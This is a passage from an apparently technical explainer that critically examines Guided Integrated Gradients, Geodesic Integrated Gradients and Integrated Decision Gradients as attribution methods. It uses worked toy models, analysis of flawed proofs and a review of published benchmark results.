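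2. Plot the output and the gradient's length along the line. If both the slope of the output and the gradient are near zero everywhere, the line lies in a flat region. A long gradient where the output is flat shows where a spurious score could arise, though it doesn't prove that one has. In the example, the output levels off at t = 0.5 and the gradient rises again between 0.6 and 0.7.

3. Change the baseline, and check especially for important features that equal their baseline values. A changed score is not enough to diagnose a path artefact, because the comparison has changed as well. Moving the baseline to (0.8, 0.8) removes the large scores in the example, but it also reduces the total from 1 to 0.

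4. Perturb the input slightly, and record the output and the gradient at the input as well as the attributions. If the gradient at the input changes, the model's local behaviour may explain the new scores, as it does for max(x₁, x₂). If the output and that gradient stay the same, look for the cause elsewhere on the line. A stable score can still be an artefact: at (1, 0.9), the score of x₁ in the example is still about 5.51.

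5. Change the path while keeping both endpoints fixed, and refine the steps again for the new path. A score that disappears on another reasonable path is a path artefact. Use several paths that differ substantially, since a parallel path can cross the same steep region. A score that persists on all of them more probably reflects the model, although a finite number of paths cannot prove it. In the example, the detour through (0.6, 0.8) removes the large scores.

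## Guided Integrated Gradients, which moves low-gradient features first

A hand-picked detour exposed the artefact in the bump example, but for an image classifier the path has to come from a rule. Kapishnikov and colleagues, who had traced part of the noise in IG maps to correlated gradients on irrelevant pixels, proposed Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG), which uses the model's own gradients to choose the path. They call it an adaptive path method, their term for any method whose path depends on the model as well as on the baseline and the input.

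### The objective

Ideally, the path would minimise the total size of all the contributions along it:

cost(γ) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)| dt

Without the absolute values, this sum would equal F(x) − F(b) for every path, by completeness. Taking absolute values makes it at least |F(x) − F(b)|, and any excess comes from contributions that would otherwise cancel, either between two features or between earlier and later parts of the path for a single feature.

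Finding the optimal path would require knowing the model's gradient everywhere in the input space, which is infeasible for a large network. That path could also go far from both endpoints. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore use a greedy approximation that considers only the gradient at the current point.

Even an exact solution would leave some scores undetermined. In the earlier example F = x₁x₂, no contribution along a rising path is negative, so the absolute contributions add up to 1 on every such path, but the scores still depend on which path is used.

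### The greedy algorithm

Guided IG starts at the baseline and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their final values, select those with the smallest absolute partial derivatives. For images, Kapishnikov and colleagues select 10% at a time.
3. Move the selected features towards their final values and leave the others where they are.
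4. Add to each selected feature's score its partial derivative times the distance it moved.

Each step shortens the remaining distance to the input, summed over all features, by the same amount. If the selected features reach their input values before the step has covered that amount, the algorithm selects another batch using the same gradient. It stops when every feature has reached its input value.

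The following model shows how this can remove a path artefact:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 12x₁x₂(1 − x₂)

x₁ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0 or 1, but it has a large effect when x₂ is in between. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG gives the scores (2, −1). The table traces Guided IG as it moves one feature at a time in steps of 0.5.

| Current point | Size of x₁'s derivative | Size of x₂'s derivative | Move |
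|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | x₁ to 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 7 | x₁ to 1 |
| (1, 0) | finished | 13 | x₂ to 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | finished | 1 | x₂ to 1 |

Exact integration along this path gives scores of (0, 1). Moving x₂ first would give the same scores, so the 2 points IG gives x₁ are an artefact of its path.

Guided IG did not find the minimum-cost path, though. While x₂ moves, the output climbs to about 3.5 and then falls to 1, so the path's cost is about 6.0, compared with 5.1 for the straight line. Moving x₂ first would have given the minimum cost of 1, but the greedy rule did not select that order because x₂ had the larger derivative at the start. The scores are still free of the artefact because the rise and fall cancel within x₂'s score.

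The greedy rule also depends on the features' units. The objective multiplies each derivative by the distance the feature moves, but the rule compares only the derivatives. Take F = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂ with the same endpoints. At first x₁ has the smaller derivative, so it moves first and the scores are (1, 3). If we record x₂ in a unit ten times smaller, so that it runs from 0 to 10, its derivative shrinks by a factor of ten. Now x₂ moves first and the scores are (2, 2). IG gives (1.5, 2.5) in both units. Pixels usually share a scale, so this problem is more serious for tabular data that mixes features such as age and income.

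Guided IG does not help if the derivatives are always equal in size, because it selects every feature that ties for the smallest derivative and moves them together. In the earlier sigmoid example, with weights (1, −1), both features always tie, so the path is the straight line and the input (1, 0.9) gets the same scores as under IG, about (10, −9). The same thing happens in the bump example. Changing the second weight in the sigmoid example from −1 to −0.99 breaks the tie. Guided IG then gives about (1, 0), while IG still gives about (9.2, −8.2).

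No feature reverses direction on a Guided IG path, so a black pixel still scores zero with a black baseline. The path can be up to √N times as long as the straight line, where N is the number of features. For the colour photograph considered earlier, that limit is 388 times. Guided IG computes about as many gradients as IG, but it must compute them one after another for a single image because each point on the path depends on the previous gradient. Salek and Enguehard report times of about 5 seconds per image for Guided IG and 1 second for IG.

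### Anchors

A path that strays far from the straight line can pass through images unlike anything in the training data. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues add a penalty to the objective for distance from the line. They approximate the penalty with anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the line that the path must pass through. With K anchors, the algorithm runs Guided IG separately on K + 1 segments and adds up the scores. Without anchors, the path has no such constraint, and it approaches the IG path as the number of anchors grows.

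Anchors can bring back the artefacts that Guided IG is meant to avoid. In the traced example, one anchor at (0.5, 0.5), where x₁ has its steepest effect, changes the scores from (0, 1) to about (1.08, −0.08), roughly halfway to IG's (2, −1). In the second segment, x₂ moves first until it reaches about 0.76. By then x₂ has the larger derivative, so x₁ moves even though its derivative is still about 2.2.

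### The closed-path test

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided IG on loops that start at an image A, go to a random point B, then to a random point C, and return to A. They applied the attribution method to each of the three segments and added the scores. They argue that the correct total for every feature is zero, which would make any other total an error.

They used 50 random loops for each of 200 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the mean squared error.

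| Method | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Guided IG | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Guided IG reduced the error by a factor of 3.6 to 5.2. The importance of this reduction depends on whether zero is the correct value.

Kapishnikov and colleagues define the true attribution as the average over all possible paths between the endpoints. For paths from A back to A, this average is zero because each path's scores cancel those of its reverse. This assumes that every path has the same weight as its reverse. A more serious problem is that the test fixes a loop that visits B before C instead of averaging over all paths from A to A. The reverse loop, which would cancel its scores, visits C before B and is therefore left out.

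A feature's scores around a closed loop can have a non-zero total even when the attribution of each segment is undisputed. An example is F = x₁x₂ on the path around the unit square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0). Only one feature changes on each side. If unchanged features score zero, completeness requires that the changing feature receive the whole change in output. The output changes by 0, 1, −1 and 0 along the four sides, so the totals are −1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. IG and Guided IG both give this result, as does any other method that meets these two conditions.

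The test also favours methods with smaller scores, because it measures squared error without adjusting for score size. The results fit the claim that Guided IG accumulates less noise, but they don't show that its scores are more accurate.

### Localisation and other benchmarks

Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran localisation tests, which they scored by AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside the marked region ranks above a random pixel outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

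A second test, the softmax information curve (SIC), reveals the highest-scored parts of an image first and measures how quickly the model's predicted probability recovers. It needs no marked regions. The localisation results below use a black baseline, and the SIC results use both black and white baselines. The edge detector scores each pixel by its contrast with its neighbours, without using the model.

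| Method | Localisation, ImageNet (Inception) | Localisation, Open Images | Localisation, retinal images | SIC, ImageNet (Inception) | SIC, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 | 0.371 | 0.537 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.694 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.516 | 0.634 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0.701 |
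| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.690 | 0.615 | 0.865 | 0.551 | 0.734 |

On 3,965 ImageNet photographs, Guided IG without anchors raised the localisation AUC from 0.655 to 0.712. It also outperformed IG on Open Images, a second collection of photographs, but there it was only slightly better than the edge detector, and IG was worse than the edge detector.

Part of Guided IG's advantage depends on the baseline. Its lead over IG on Open Images shrank from 0.073 with a black baseline to 0.007 with the average of two random baselines.

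The result reversed on 165 retinal photographs, where Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, far below IG and slightly below the edge detector. With 20 anchors, it scored 0.863 and beat IG. One possible reason is that the unanchored path passes through partly revealed retinas that the model handles badly, but Kapishnikov and colleagues did not test this.

On the two datasets of natural photographs, using more anchors lowered the localisation AUC but raised the SIC score. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default. Without marked regions, someone applying the method to a new kind of image would have little basis for choosing another number, and even with them the two tests might disagree.

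Salek and Enguehard obtained weaker results for Guided IG when they compared it with their own method. Their benchmark on half-moons data checks whether the points with the largest total attribution scores belong to the expected class. Guided IG scored 0.361, compared with 0.487 for IG and 0.299 for a random ranking. A path that moves one of two coordinates at a time has few ways around a curved boundary, which may explain some of the gap. In an ablation test on 100 photographs from Pascal VOC, Guided IG scored 0.20 and IG 0.21, so the extra computation brought no benefit in that test.

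### Whether Guided IG preserves symmetry

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG satisfies the symmetry axiom, but the taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey lists the method as losing symmetry. The proof is correct, provided the algorithm keeps tied features together.

The axiom covers two interchangeable features whose values equal each other at each endpoint, including the start of the path. Whenever their values are equal, their partial derivatives are too, because a small increase in either feature has the same effect. The algorithm therefore selects both or neither and moves them at the same speed, so they stay equal along the whole path and receive equal scores. *IG2* (2024) applies the last step of this argument to a different gradient-dependent path.

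Relabelling the features also relabels their derivatives, so Guided Integrated Gradients selects the same features under their new names. Sarpong and Commey nonetheless object that a path that depends on the gradients no longer treats features interchangeably. They offer no proof, and they wrongly describe the method as following the steepest derivative, when it moves low-gradient features first.

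The scores can depend on how a program handles features with tied derivatives. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both derivatives are zero at the start. If the tied features move together, the scores are (0.5, 0.5). If the program moves x₁ first, they are (0, 1), which violates symmetry. Kapishnikov and colleagues' pseudocode keeps ties together because it selects every feature whose derivative is at or below a threshold. Rounding errors could separate them, as could a program that sorts the derivatives and takes exactly 10% of the features.

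Kapishnikov and colleagues add that their proof is consistent with IG's uniqueness, because the straight line satisfies symmetry for every function, whereas their path is specific to one function. Salek and Enguehard repeat this. But symmetry does not single out the straight line, even among paths that ignore the model. Lerma and Lucas showed this with their curved path, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a second counterexample.

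Guided IG does not preserve linearity, although Sarpong and Commey also list it as preserved, because adding two models can change the path. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Guided IG gives (2, 0) for x₁ + x₁x₂ and (−1, 0) for −x₁. The sum of the two models is x₁x₂, so linearity would require scores of (1, 0), but Guided IG gives (0.5, 0.5). Guided IG still meets the weaker linearity condition in the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.

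### Jumps between nearby inputs

Guided IG's scores can jump after a small change in the input, even for a smooth model, contrary to the taxonomy's remaining claim that they change continuously. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), the scores are about (0, 0.99) at the input (1, 0.99) and about (0.99, 0) at (0.99, 1). The two derivatives are tied at the baseline, and the feature with further to go moves slightly ahead. It then has the smaller derivative, so it continues to its final value before the other moves again. IG gives about (0.5, 0.5) at both inputs.

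A jump does not require a tie at the baseline. Consider three features, a baseline of zero and the model

F = x₂ + (x₁ + 0.5)x₃ + 10x₂x₃

At the baseline the derivatives are 0, 1 and 0.5, so x₁ moves first. Once x₁ reaches its final value, x₂'s derivative is 1 and x₃'s is x₁ + 0.5. If x₁ ends below 0.5, x₃ moves next, and x₂ later receives all 10 points from the product term. If x₁ ends above 0.5, x₂ moves before x₃.

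| Input | Output | Guided IG scores | IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 1, 1) | 11.99 | (0, 11, 0.99) | (0.245, 6, 5.745) |
| (0.51, 1, 1) | 12.01 | (0, 1, 11.01) | (0.255, 6, 5.755) |

Changing x₁ by 0.02 shifts 10 points of Guided IG's attribution from x₂ to x₃, although x₁ scores zero and the output barely changes. The model is a polynomial, so its gradient is smooth, and IG's scores hardly change. Guided IG can therefore introduce instability that IG does not have.

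Changing the order of a few pixels in a photograph might barely affect the attribution map, since the algorithm moves thousands at a time. But an early change also alters the later gradients, which can reorder other pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues did not compare the maps of nearby images, so their experiments don't show how large such jumps are in trained networks.

Anchors make the jump smaller, because a change of order can then affect only a short segment. With 20 anchors, x₂ and x₃ each move only 1/21 per segment, and their order differs between the two inputs only in the last segment. The jump shrinks from 10 to about 0.02. However, anchors also keep the path close to the straight line, even where that line crosses a steep region.

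## Geodesic Integrated Gradients, which looks for a path of least cost

Guided IG chooses each move from the gradient at the current point, so it can miss a path that is better overall. Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic Integrated Gradients (Geodesic IG) instead searches for the best path as a whole. It measures path length using the model's gradients and integrates along the shortest path, called a geodesic. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) also uses geodesics, but bases its measure of length on the data instead of the model.

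### A length that counts only changes in output

In ordinary geometry, a small step δ has a squared length of δ·δ. Salek and Enguehard replace this with δᵀGδ, where

G = ∇F ∇Fᵀ

The entry of G for features i and j is the product of their two partial derivatives. Multiplying out gives δᵀGδ = (∇F · δ)², so the length of a small step is the size of the change in output it causes. The length of a whole path is

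L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

This is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along the path, with falls added to rises rather than subtracted from them. Stretches where the output stays constant add nothing.

L is at least |F(x) − F(b)|, and it equals that value whenever the output never reverses direction along the path. Every such path is therefore a shortest path. In the earlier sigmoid example, the output rises all the way along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9), so that line is a geodesic under G, even though it produced the scores (10, −9).

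Choosing a shortest path does not determine the scores for F = x₁x₂. Every rising path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has the minimum length of 1, so the scores (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all come from shortest paths.

This is because L depends only on the directional derivative along the path. Path artefacts come from the part of the gradient perpendicular to the path, which has no effect on L. A path can therefore run through a very steep region without increasing L, as long as the model's output rises steadily along it.

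This non-uniqueness also affects symmetry, which Salek and Enguehard say their method preserves. It does if there is exactly one shortest path. Swapping two interchangeable features turns a shortest path into a shortest path between the same endpoints, so if there is only one, the swap must leave it unchanged. But for x₁x₂, a program could return the path that moves x₁ first, which gives the two features unequal scores of (0, 1).

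### No-cancellation completeness

Salek and Enguehard justify geodesics with a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |F(x) − F(b)|

Scores of 10 and −9 for a change of 1 in the model's output satisfy ordinary completeness but violate the new axiom, because their absolute values sum to 19 rather than 1. For a path attribution method, whose scores satisfy ordinary completeness, the new axiom holds exactly when no two features have scores of opposite sign.

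Salek and Enguehard point out that neither kind of completeness implies the other. If the output rises by 1, the scores (−1, 0) satisfy the new axiom but not ordinary completeness. They recommend the new axiom for classification, where they expect features to support a prediction together. They suggest that ordinary completeness may be more appropriate for a model of house prices, in which more bedrooms raise the price and a greater distance from the city lowers it.

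The central theorem is that, for any continuously differentiable model for which a geodesic exists, a smooth path satisfies no-cancellation completeness if and only if it is a geodesic under G.

A linear model disproves this. Let F = x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so every path gives the scores (2, −1). Their absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by 1, so no path between these endpoints satisfies the axiom. This includes the straight line, which is a geodesic because the output rises steadily along it.

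The house-price example has the same structure. If the theorem were true, a geodesic would remove the opposing contributions of bedrooms and distance, and the axiom would need no exemption for such models.

The earlier bump example disproves both directions of the theorem:

- On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises to 1 and then stays level, so the line is a geodesic. Its scores are (5.5, −4.5), with absolute values that sum to 10.
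- The detour through (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.5, 0.5), which satisfies the axiom. But the output falls and recovers on the way. If the bump is symmetric, the fall is at least 5, so the detour has a length of at least 11 and is not a geodesic.

In this example, the measure of length prefers the path with the artefact to the path without it.

### Where the proof fails

The proof starts from the equation that defines geodesics in curved geometry. It claims that, under G, this equation forces the path to run parallel to the gradient at every point. If the path did so, its velocity would be λ(t)∇F for some number λ(t), and feature i would contribute

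λ(t) (∂F/∂xᵢ)²

at each point. These contributions would all have the same sign as λ, so nothing could cancel. This last step is correct if λ keeps one sign.

The claim about the direction of the path is incorrect. A path is shortest under G as long as the output never reverses along it, and such a path can run at almost any angle to the gradient. For F = x₁ − x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) runs in the direction (2, 1), while the gradient points in the direction (1, −1). A path that followed the gradient from (0, 0) would pass through (2, −2) and never reach (2, 1).

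This is usually the case because, wherever the gradient is not zero, only one curve through the baseline runs parallel to it, and in a space with many features almost no input lies on that curve. The standard geodesic equation also requires the inverse of G, which doesn't exist when there is more than one feature.

The proof of the converse has two further gaps. It assumes that a feature with a positive total score contributes positively all along the path, but in the detour above, x₂ contributes negatively and then positively, for a positive total. It then infers that if no contribution changes sign, the path runs parallel to the gradient. For F = x₁ + x₂, no contribution changes sign along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), but this line is not parallel to the gradient (1, 1).

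A weaker result does hold. Guided IG tries to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions along the path. If this sum equals |F(x) − F(b)|, the path is a geodesic under G and satisfies no-cancellation completeness. This follows because the sum is at least Σᵢ |Aᵢ|, where contributions of opposite sign can cancel within a feature's total, and at least L(γ), where different features' contributions can offset each other before the absolute value is taken. Both of these are at least |F(x) − F(b)|, so they must equal it when the sum does. But such a path may not exist, and for F = x₁ − x₂ the smallest possible sum is 3.

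### Adding a small amount of ordinary length

Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that G is degenerate, meaning that some steps have zero length. They say that geodesics are therefore not unique in flat regions, but report that this caused no practical problems in their experiments. G is also degenerate where the model is steep, because any small step perpendicular to the gradient has zero length under G.

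The proposed remedy is the regularised metric G + εI, which adds ordinary squared length multiplied by a small number ε. Every step then has a positive length, which removes the degeneracy. The artefact in the sigmoid example remains, however, and a small ε makes it worse.

To see why, take any model of the form F = g(w·x), where the output changes only in the direction of w. The regularised metric measures movement along the boundary in the ordinary way, up to the constant factor √ε. It stretches movement across the boundary by a further factor of

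√(1 + ‖w‖² g′(w·x)² / ε)

This factor varies only in the direction of w. Stretching the space along w by this factor turns the measured lengths into ordinary ones, so the metric is flat and its geodesics are straight lines in the stretched space. A straight line there moves perpendicular to w at a constant rate per unit of stretched distance. If ε is small, most of the stretched distance lies in the steep band, so most of the perpendicular movement happens there too. In the original space, the path therefore moves along the boundary while crossing it.

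Pythagoras' theorem gives another way to see this. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9) has to raise the output by 1 and move about 1.34 sideways. If ε is 0.01, the sideways movement alone has a length of about 0.13. If the path moves sideways first and then climbs, its length is the sum of the two, about 1.13. If it does both together, its length is the hypotenuse, about 1.01.

Sliding along the boundary is the worst way to cross it, because the path then makes as much of its sideways movement as possible where the perpendicular gradient is large. In the sigmoid example, the scores approach (32.2, −31.2) as ε approaches zero. At ε = 1 they are already about (31, −30), compared with (10, −9) for IG. A large enough ε returns the path to the straight line.

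### The nearest-neighbour graph

Neither of the two search methods that Salek and Enguehard implemented minimises the length under G or G + εI. The first is for models with few features and searches a network of data points. The released code, *Source code for tint.attr.geodesic_ig*, carries it out as follows:

1. Combine a sample of data with the inputs and baselines, and link each point to its nearest neighbours. Salek and Enguehard used 15 neighbours.
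2. Evaluate the gradient at several positions along each link, five by default. The cost of the link is the average length of the gradient times the length of the link.
3. Find the cheapest chain of links between the input and the baseline with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from one point and always extends the cheapest route found so far.
4. Apply IG to each link in the chain and add up the scores.

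The paper's formula for the last step multiplies the gradients by each feature's whole displacement from baseline to input, which would generally break completeness on a bent path. The code correctly uses the displacement along each link instead.

The cost used in the second step differs from length under G. A small step δ has length |∇F · δ| under G, but its cost in the graph is ‖∇F‖ ‖δ‖, which is larger unless δ is parallel to the gradient. Moving sideways, perpendicular to the gradient, therefore adds to a path's cost where the model is steep. The graph search favours paths that move sideways where the model is flat and then cross the boundary along the gradient.

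The table compares four paths from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9) in the sigmoid example.

| Path | Scores | Length under G | Graph cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (10.00, −9.00) | 1.00 | 19.0 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Geodesic of G + εI as ε approaches 0 | (32.2, −31.2) | 1.00 | 63 |
| Straight to (0.95, 0.95), then straight to (1, 0.9) | (0.51, 0.49) | 1.00 | 1.02 |

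The four paths have the same G but different graph costs. With enough sample points, the graph search would choose a path close to the last one, whose scores are about (0.5, 0.5) and satisfy no-cancellation completeness. The good results in this example come from the graph cost, which differs from the cost in the theorem.

The graph cost also makes the flawed proof useful in a more limited case. This cost is never less than |F(x) − F(b)|, and it equals that bound only if the path runs parallel to the gradient wherever the gradient is not zero and the output never reverses direction. Every contribution on such a path has the same sign, so the axiom holds. Paths can come close to the bound when a classifier is almost flat away from its boundary, but not for the linear model F = x₁ − x₂, where the lowest cost is about 3.2.

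### What a head-on crossing attributes

When a path crosses a straight boundary at a right angle, feature i receives the fraction wᵢ²/‖w‖² of the change in output. For F = g(2x₁ − x₂), the scores are (0.8, 0.2), the same split that *IDGI* gives for the linear model 2x₁ − x₂. The feature x₂ gets a positive score even when it is higher in the input than in the baseline, although raising it lowers the output. This happens because the path raises x₂ too far where the model is flat, then lowers it during the crossing.

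These scores also hardly change between inputs in the flat region, because once the path has crossed the boundary, it can reach any of them at almost no extra cost. This prevents the instability in the sigmoid example, but it can also remove legitimate differences between inputs.

The lender's model from the earlier example approves anyone with either a high income or large savings. Income (x₁) and savings (x₂) each range from 0 to 1, and the model's output rises steeply when either passes 0.5 and is flat elsewhere. An applicant with no income and the maximum savings has the input (0, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives the scores (0, 1), which attribute the approval to savings.

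Another path raises income to 1, then raises savings to 1, then lowers income to 0. The output rises only during the first leg, so the scores are (1, 0), which attributes the approval to an income that the applicant doesn't have. This path is shortest under G, satisfies no-cancellation completeness and has the same minimal graph cost as the direct path. In a trained model, slight slopes in the nearly flat regions could determine which of the two paths is chosen.

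The same freedom can help when both the object and the baseline are black, because the path can brighten a black pixel and then darken it again. In the photograph of black jets, the Geodesic IG map marks the jets as important. Whether that is correct depends on the model. As the lender example shows, a non-zero score for an unchanged feature can also be misleading.

The sample of points limits the graph method as well. If the graph has separate pieces, the code warns the user and connects each pair of pieces by a single link. If two well-separated crescents formed such pieces, every path from one to the other would cross the boundary at the same place, and all the inputs in the far crescent would receive similar scores for that reason alone.

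Long links cause a different problem. If a link crosses a thin, steep band between two of its five gradient samples, the calculated cost is far too low and the scores leave out the rise in output. Dijkstra's algorithm would tend to select these links because their calculated cost is low. The code can report the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output, which would reveal this error.

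### The variational search

For photographs, a graph would need an impractical number of points to cover the space between baseline and input, so Salek and Enguehard instead start with a series of points on the straight line and move them by stochastic variational inference. This method assigns each path an energy and treats low-energy paths as more probable. It then fits a normal distribution to the displacement of each point, adjusting the means and spreads to match those probabilities as closely as possible, and uses the mean displacements to form the new path.

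The paper prints the energy as

E(γ) = Σᵢ [d(γᵢ, γᵢ⁰) − β‖∇F(γᵢ)‖]

Here γᵢ is the i-th point on the path, γᵢ⁰ is its original position on the straight line, and d is the distance between them. The number β sets the balance between staying near the line and responding to the gradient.

The minus sign contradicts the stated purpose. With a positive β, a larger gradient lowers the energy, so the search would favour steep regions instead of avoiding them. The formula needs a plus sign or a negative β. The released graph code omits the variational search, so it doesn't show which version the experiments used. Anyone reproducing the image results should check the sign in the separate repository that Salek and Enguehard link for their experiments.

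Even with the sign corrected, the energy does not measure the length of a path, because each term depends on a single point and not on the step from one point to the next. Crossing a boundary head-on therefore has no direct advantage over sliding along it. The energy pushes points out of the steep band, which may leave one long step across it, and the sum of gradients could then miss much of the rise in output. Salek and Enguehard call the energy heuristic and say they have no formal bound on how far their paths are from true geodesics.

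The paper's description of the resulting paths is also inconsistent. The caption to a plot of sampled half-moons paths describes them as nearly perpendicular to the large gradients and as crossing steep regions as quickly as possible. But a path perpendicular to the gradient runs along the boundary, and the quickest way across is parallel to the gradient, as the proof of the theorem requires.

The search can also move the endpoints, because a nearby point with a lower gradient may have less energy. Salek and Enguehard discourage this with an extra penalty on the first and last 10% of the path. If the endpoints still drift, the scores add up to the change in output between images slightly different from the intended baseline and input.

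### The half-moons benchmark

Salek and Enguehard tested both search methods on half-moons data, using 8,000 points for training and 2,000 for testing. They varied the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.65 and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

For each test point, they added the absolute scores of the two coordinates. They then took the half of the points with the largest sums and calculated what they call purity, the fraction of those points that the network assigned to the upper crescent. They expect points in the upper crescent to have larger attributions because the baseline has an output near zero for that class.

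The summary measure is the area under the curve of purity against noise. The noise range is 0.6 wide, so a perfect method would score about 0.60 and a random one about 0.30. Dividing each area by 0.6 gives the average purity in the last column.

| Method | Area under the purity curve | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic IG, graph | 0.531 | 0.89 |
| Occlusion | 0.520 | 0.87 |
| Geodesic IG, variational | 0.504 | 0.84 |
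| IG | 0.487 | 0.81 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.483 | 0.81 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.480 | 0.80 |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.328 | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.299 | 0.50 |

The graph method performed best, and its lead grew as the noise increased. But occlusion, which simply replaces features and observes the output, was close behind and beat the variational search. Salek and Enguehard attribute the variational search's weaker result to the difficulty of tuning its settings.

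The paper also tests Enhanced IG, an earlier method that uses a nearest-neighbour graph with ordinary distances. It prints the method's score as 470, presumably a misprint for 0.470. That would put Enhanced IG below IG, which suggests that the improvement comes from the gradient-based cost rather than the graph itself.

Purity ranks points by the sum of their absolute scores, so it does not test whether a method divides the output correctly between the two coordinates. If no-cancellation completeness holds, this sum equals |F(x) − F(b)|, and ranking points by it means ranking them by the model's output, which automatically produces high purity. A method that always gave the whole change in output to the horizontal coordinate and zero to the vertical one would do as well as any method can.

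The benchmark therefore measures how much the scores cancel. Geodesic IG was designed partly to reduce cancellation, and the graph version does so on this benchmark. But purity does not show whether the remaining scores describe the model better than IG's do.

### The Pascal VOC experiment

For the test on photographs, Salek and Enguehard used the variational search and a pretrained ConvNeXt network with a classification layer trained on Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of labelled images. They chose 100 test images at random and used a black baseline.

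Two ablation tests masked between 1% and 65% of the features in order of absolute score. The first, comprehensiveness, measures how far the probability of the class falls. The second measures the log-odds of the class after masking, with the sign reversed in the summary so that higher is better. The table gives the area for each test and the approximate computing time.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds | Seconds per image |
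|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic IG, variational | 0.27 | 1.44 | 840 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 1.28 | under 1 |
| IG | 0.21 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.20 | 1.18 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 0.19 | 1.16 | 30 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.18 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.16 | 0.94 | 60 |
| Random | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |

Geodesic IG had the best result on both tests. Its advantage over IG looks larger when both are compared with the random ranking. On comprehensiveness, IG beat random by 0.05 and Geodesic IG by 0.11. On log-odds, the margins were 0.39 and 0.58.

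Salek and Enguehard report no confidence intervals, citing the computation required. They argue that the improvement is robust because it appears in both measures and at different masking levels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures mask the same pixels in the same 100 images and use the same class probability, so an unusual sample of images would affect both.

A paired comparison would have helped and required almost no extra computation. Salek and Enguehard had scores for every method on every image, so they could have reported how often Geodesic IG beat IG and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 100 differences in score.

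The experiment took about 23 hours on a single L4 graphics processor. Salek and Enguehard lacked the resources to tune β or the learning rate, so a better-tuned version might do even better. But Geodesic IG used about 840 times as much computing time per image as IG, and they did not test IG with a similar amount of computing time, for example by averaging over many baselines.

The results also can't confirm the theorem, because the variational search does not minimise the length used in the theorem. They show that one way of moving the path produced better pixel rankings for one network on one dataset. Comparing the same search with positive, zero and negative β would show whether avoiding steep regions caused the improvement.

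Salek and Enguehard suggest faster searches, such as solving the geodesic equation directly or training a network to predict the paths. They expect the theory to apply unchanged as these methods improve. But in the sigmoid example, solving the equation more accurately under G + εI would give the sliding path, with scores of about (32, −31). A faster solver would need to use the graph's cost to find the head-on crossing.

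Nobody seems to have published a public review of the proof or an independent replication of either experiment.

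## Reweighting, averaging and data-based paths

Guided IG and Geodesic IG use the model's gradients to choose a path. Other fixes weight the points on the straight line differently, average over many lines, or build a path from the image or from a model of realistic images. Several also change the baseline. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline and the path as separate choices, and separating them helps to identify which change produced a benefit.

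### Same line, different weights

Split IG removes the saturated stretch with a cut-off. Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) instead gives each point on the line a weight equal to the rate at which the output is changing there. Let D(t) = ∇F · Δ be the directional derivative at fraction t of the line. Then

IDGᵢ = Δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(b + tΔ) · D(t) dt

In the bump example, the output is flat where the line crosses the bump, so D is zero and the bump adds nothing. With the smooth rise used earlier to show numerical error, IDG gives (1.5, 1.5), compared with IG's (5.5, −4.5). The artefact is gone, but the scores sum to 3 while the output changes by only 1.

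In general, the scores sum to the integral of D², not to the change in output. *Integrated Decision Gradients* nevertheless claims that the method satisfies IG's axioms, including completeness, when the output never falls. This is false for F = 2x, whose output changes by 2 between 0 and 1 while IDG gives a score of 4. The proof changes the variable of integration from t to the output but still multiplies each slope by Δᵢ. A path integral in the new variable would use Δᵢ/D, the feature's movement per unit of output.

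IDG also violates linearity, because doubling the model's output quadruples the scores. A feature that lowers the output can get a positive score, as with F = −x, where the score is +1. IDG still satisfies the dummy axiom, implementation invariance and symmetry.

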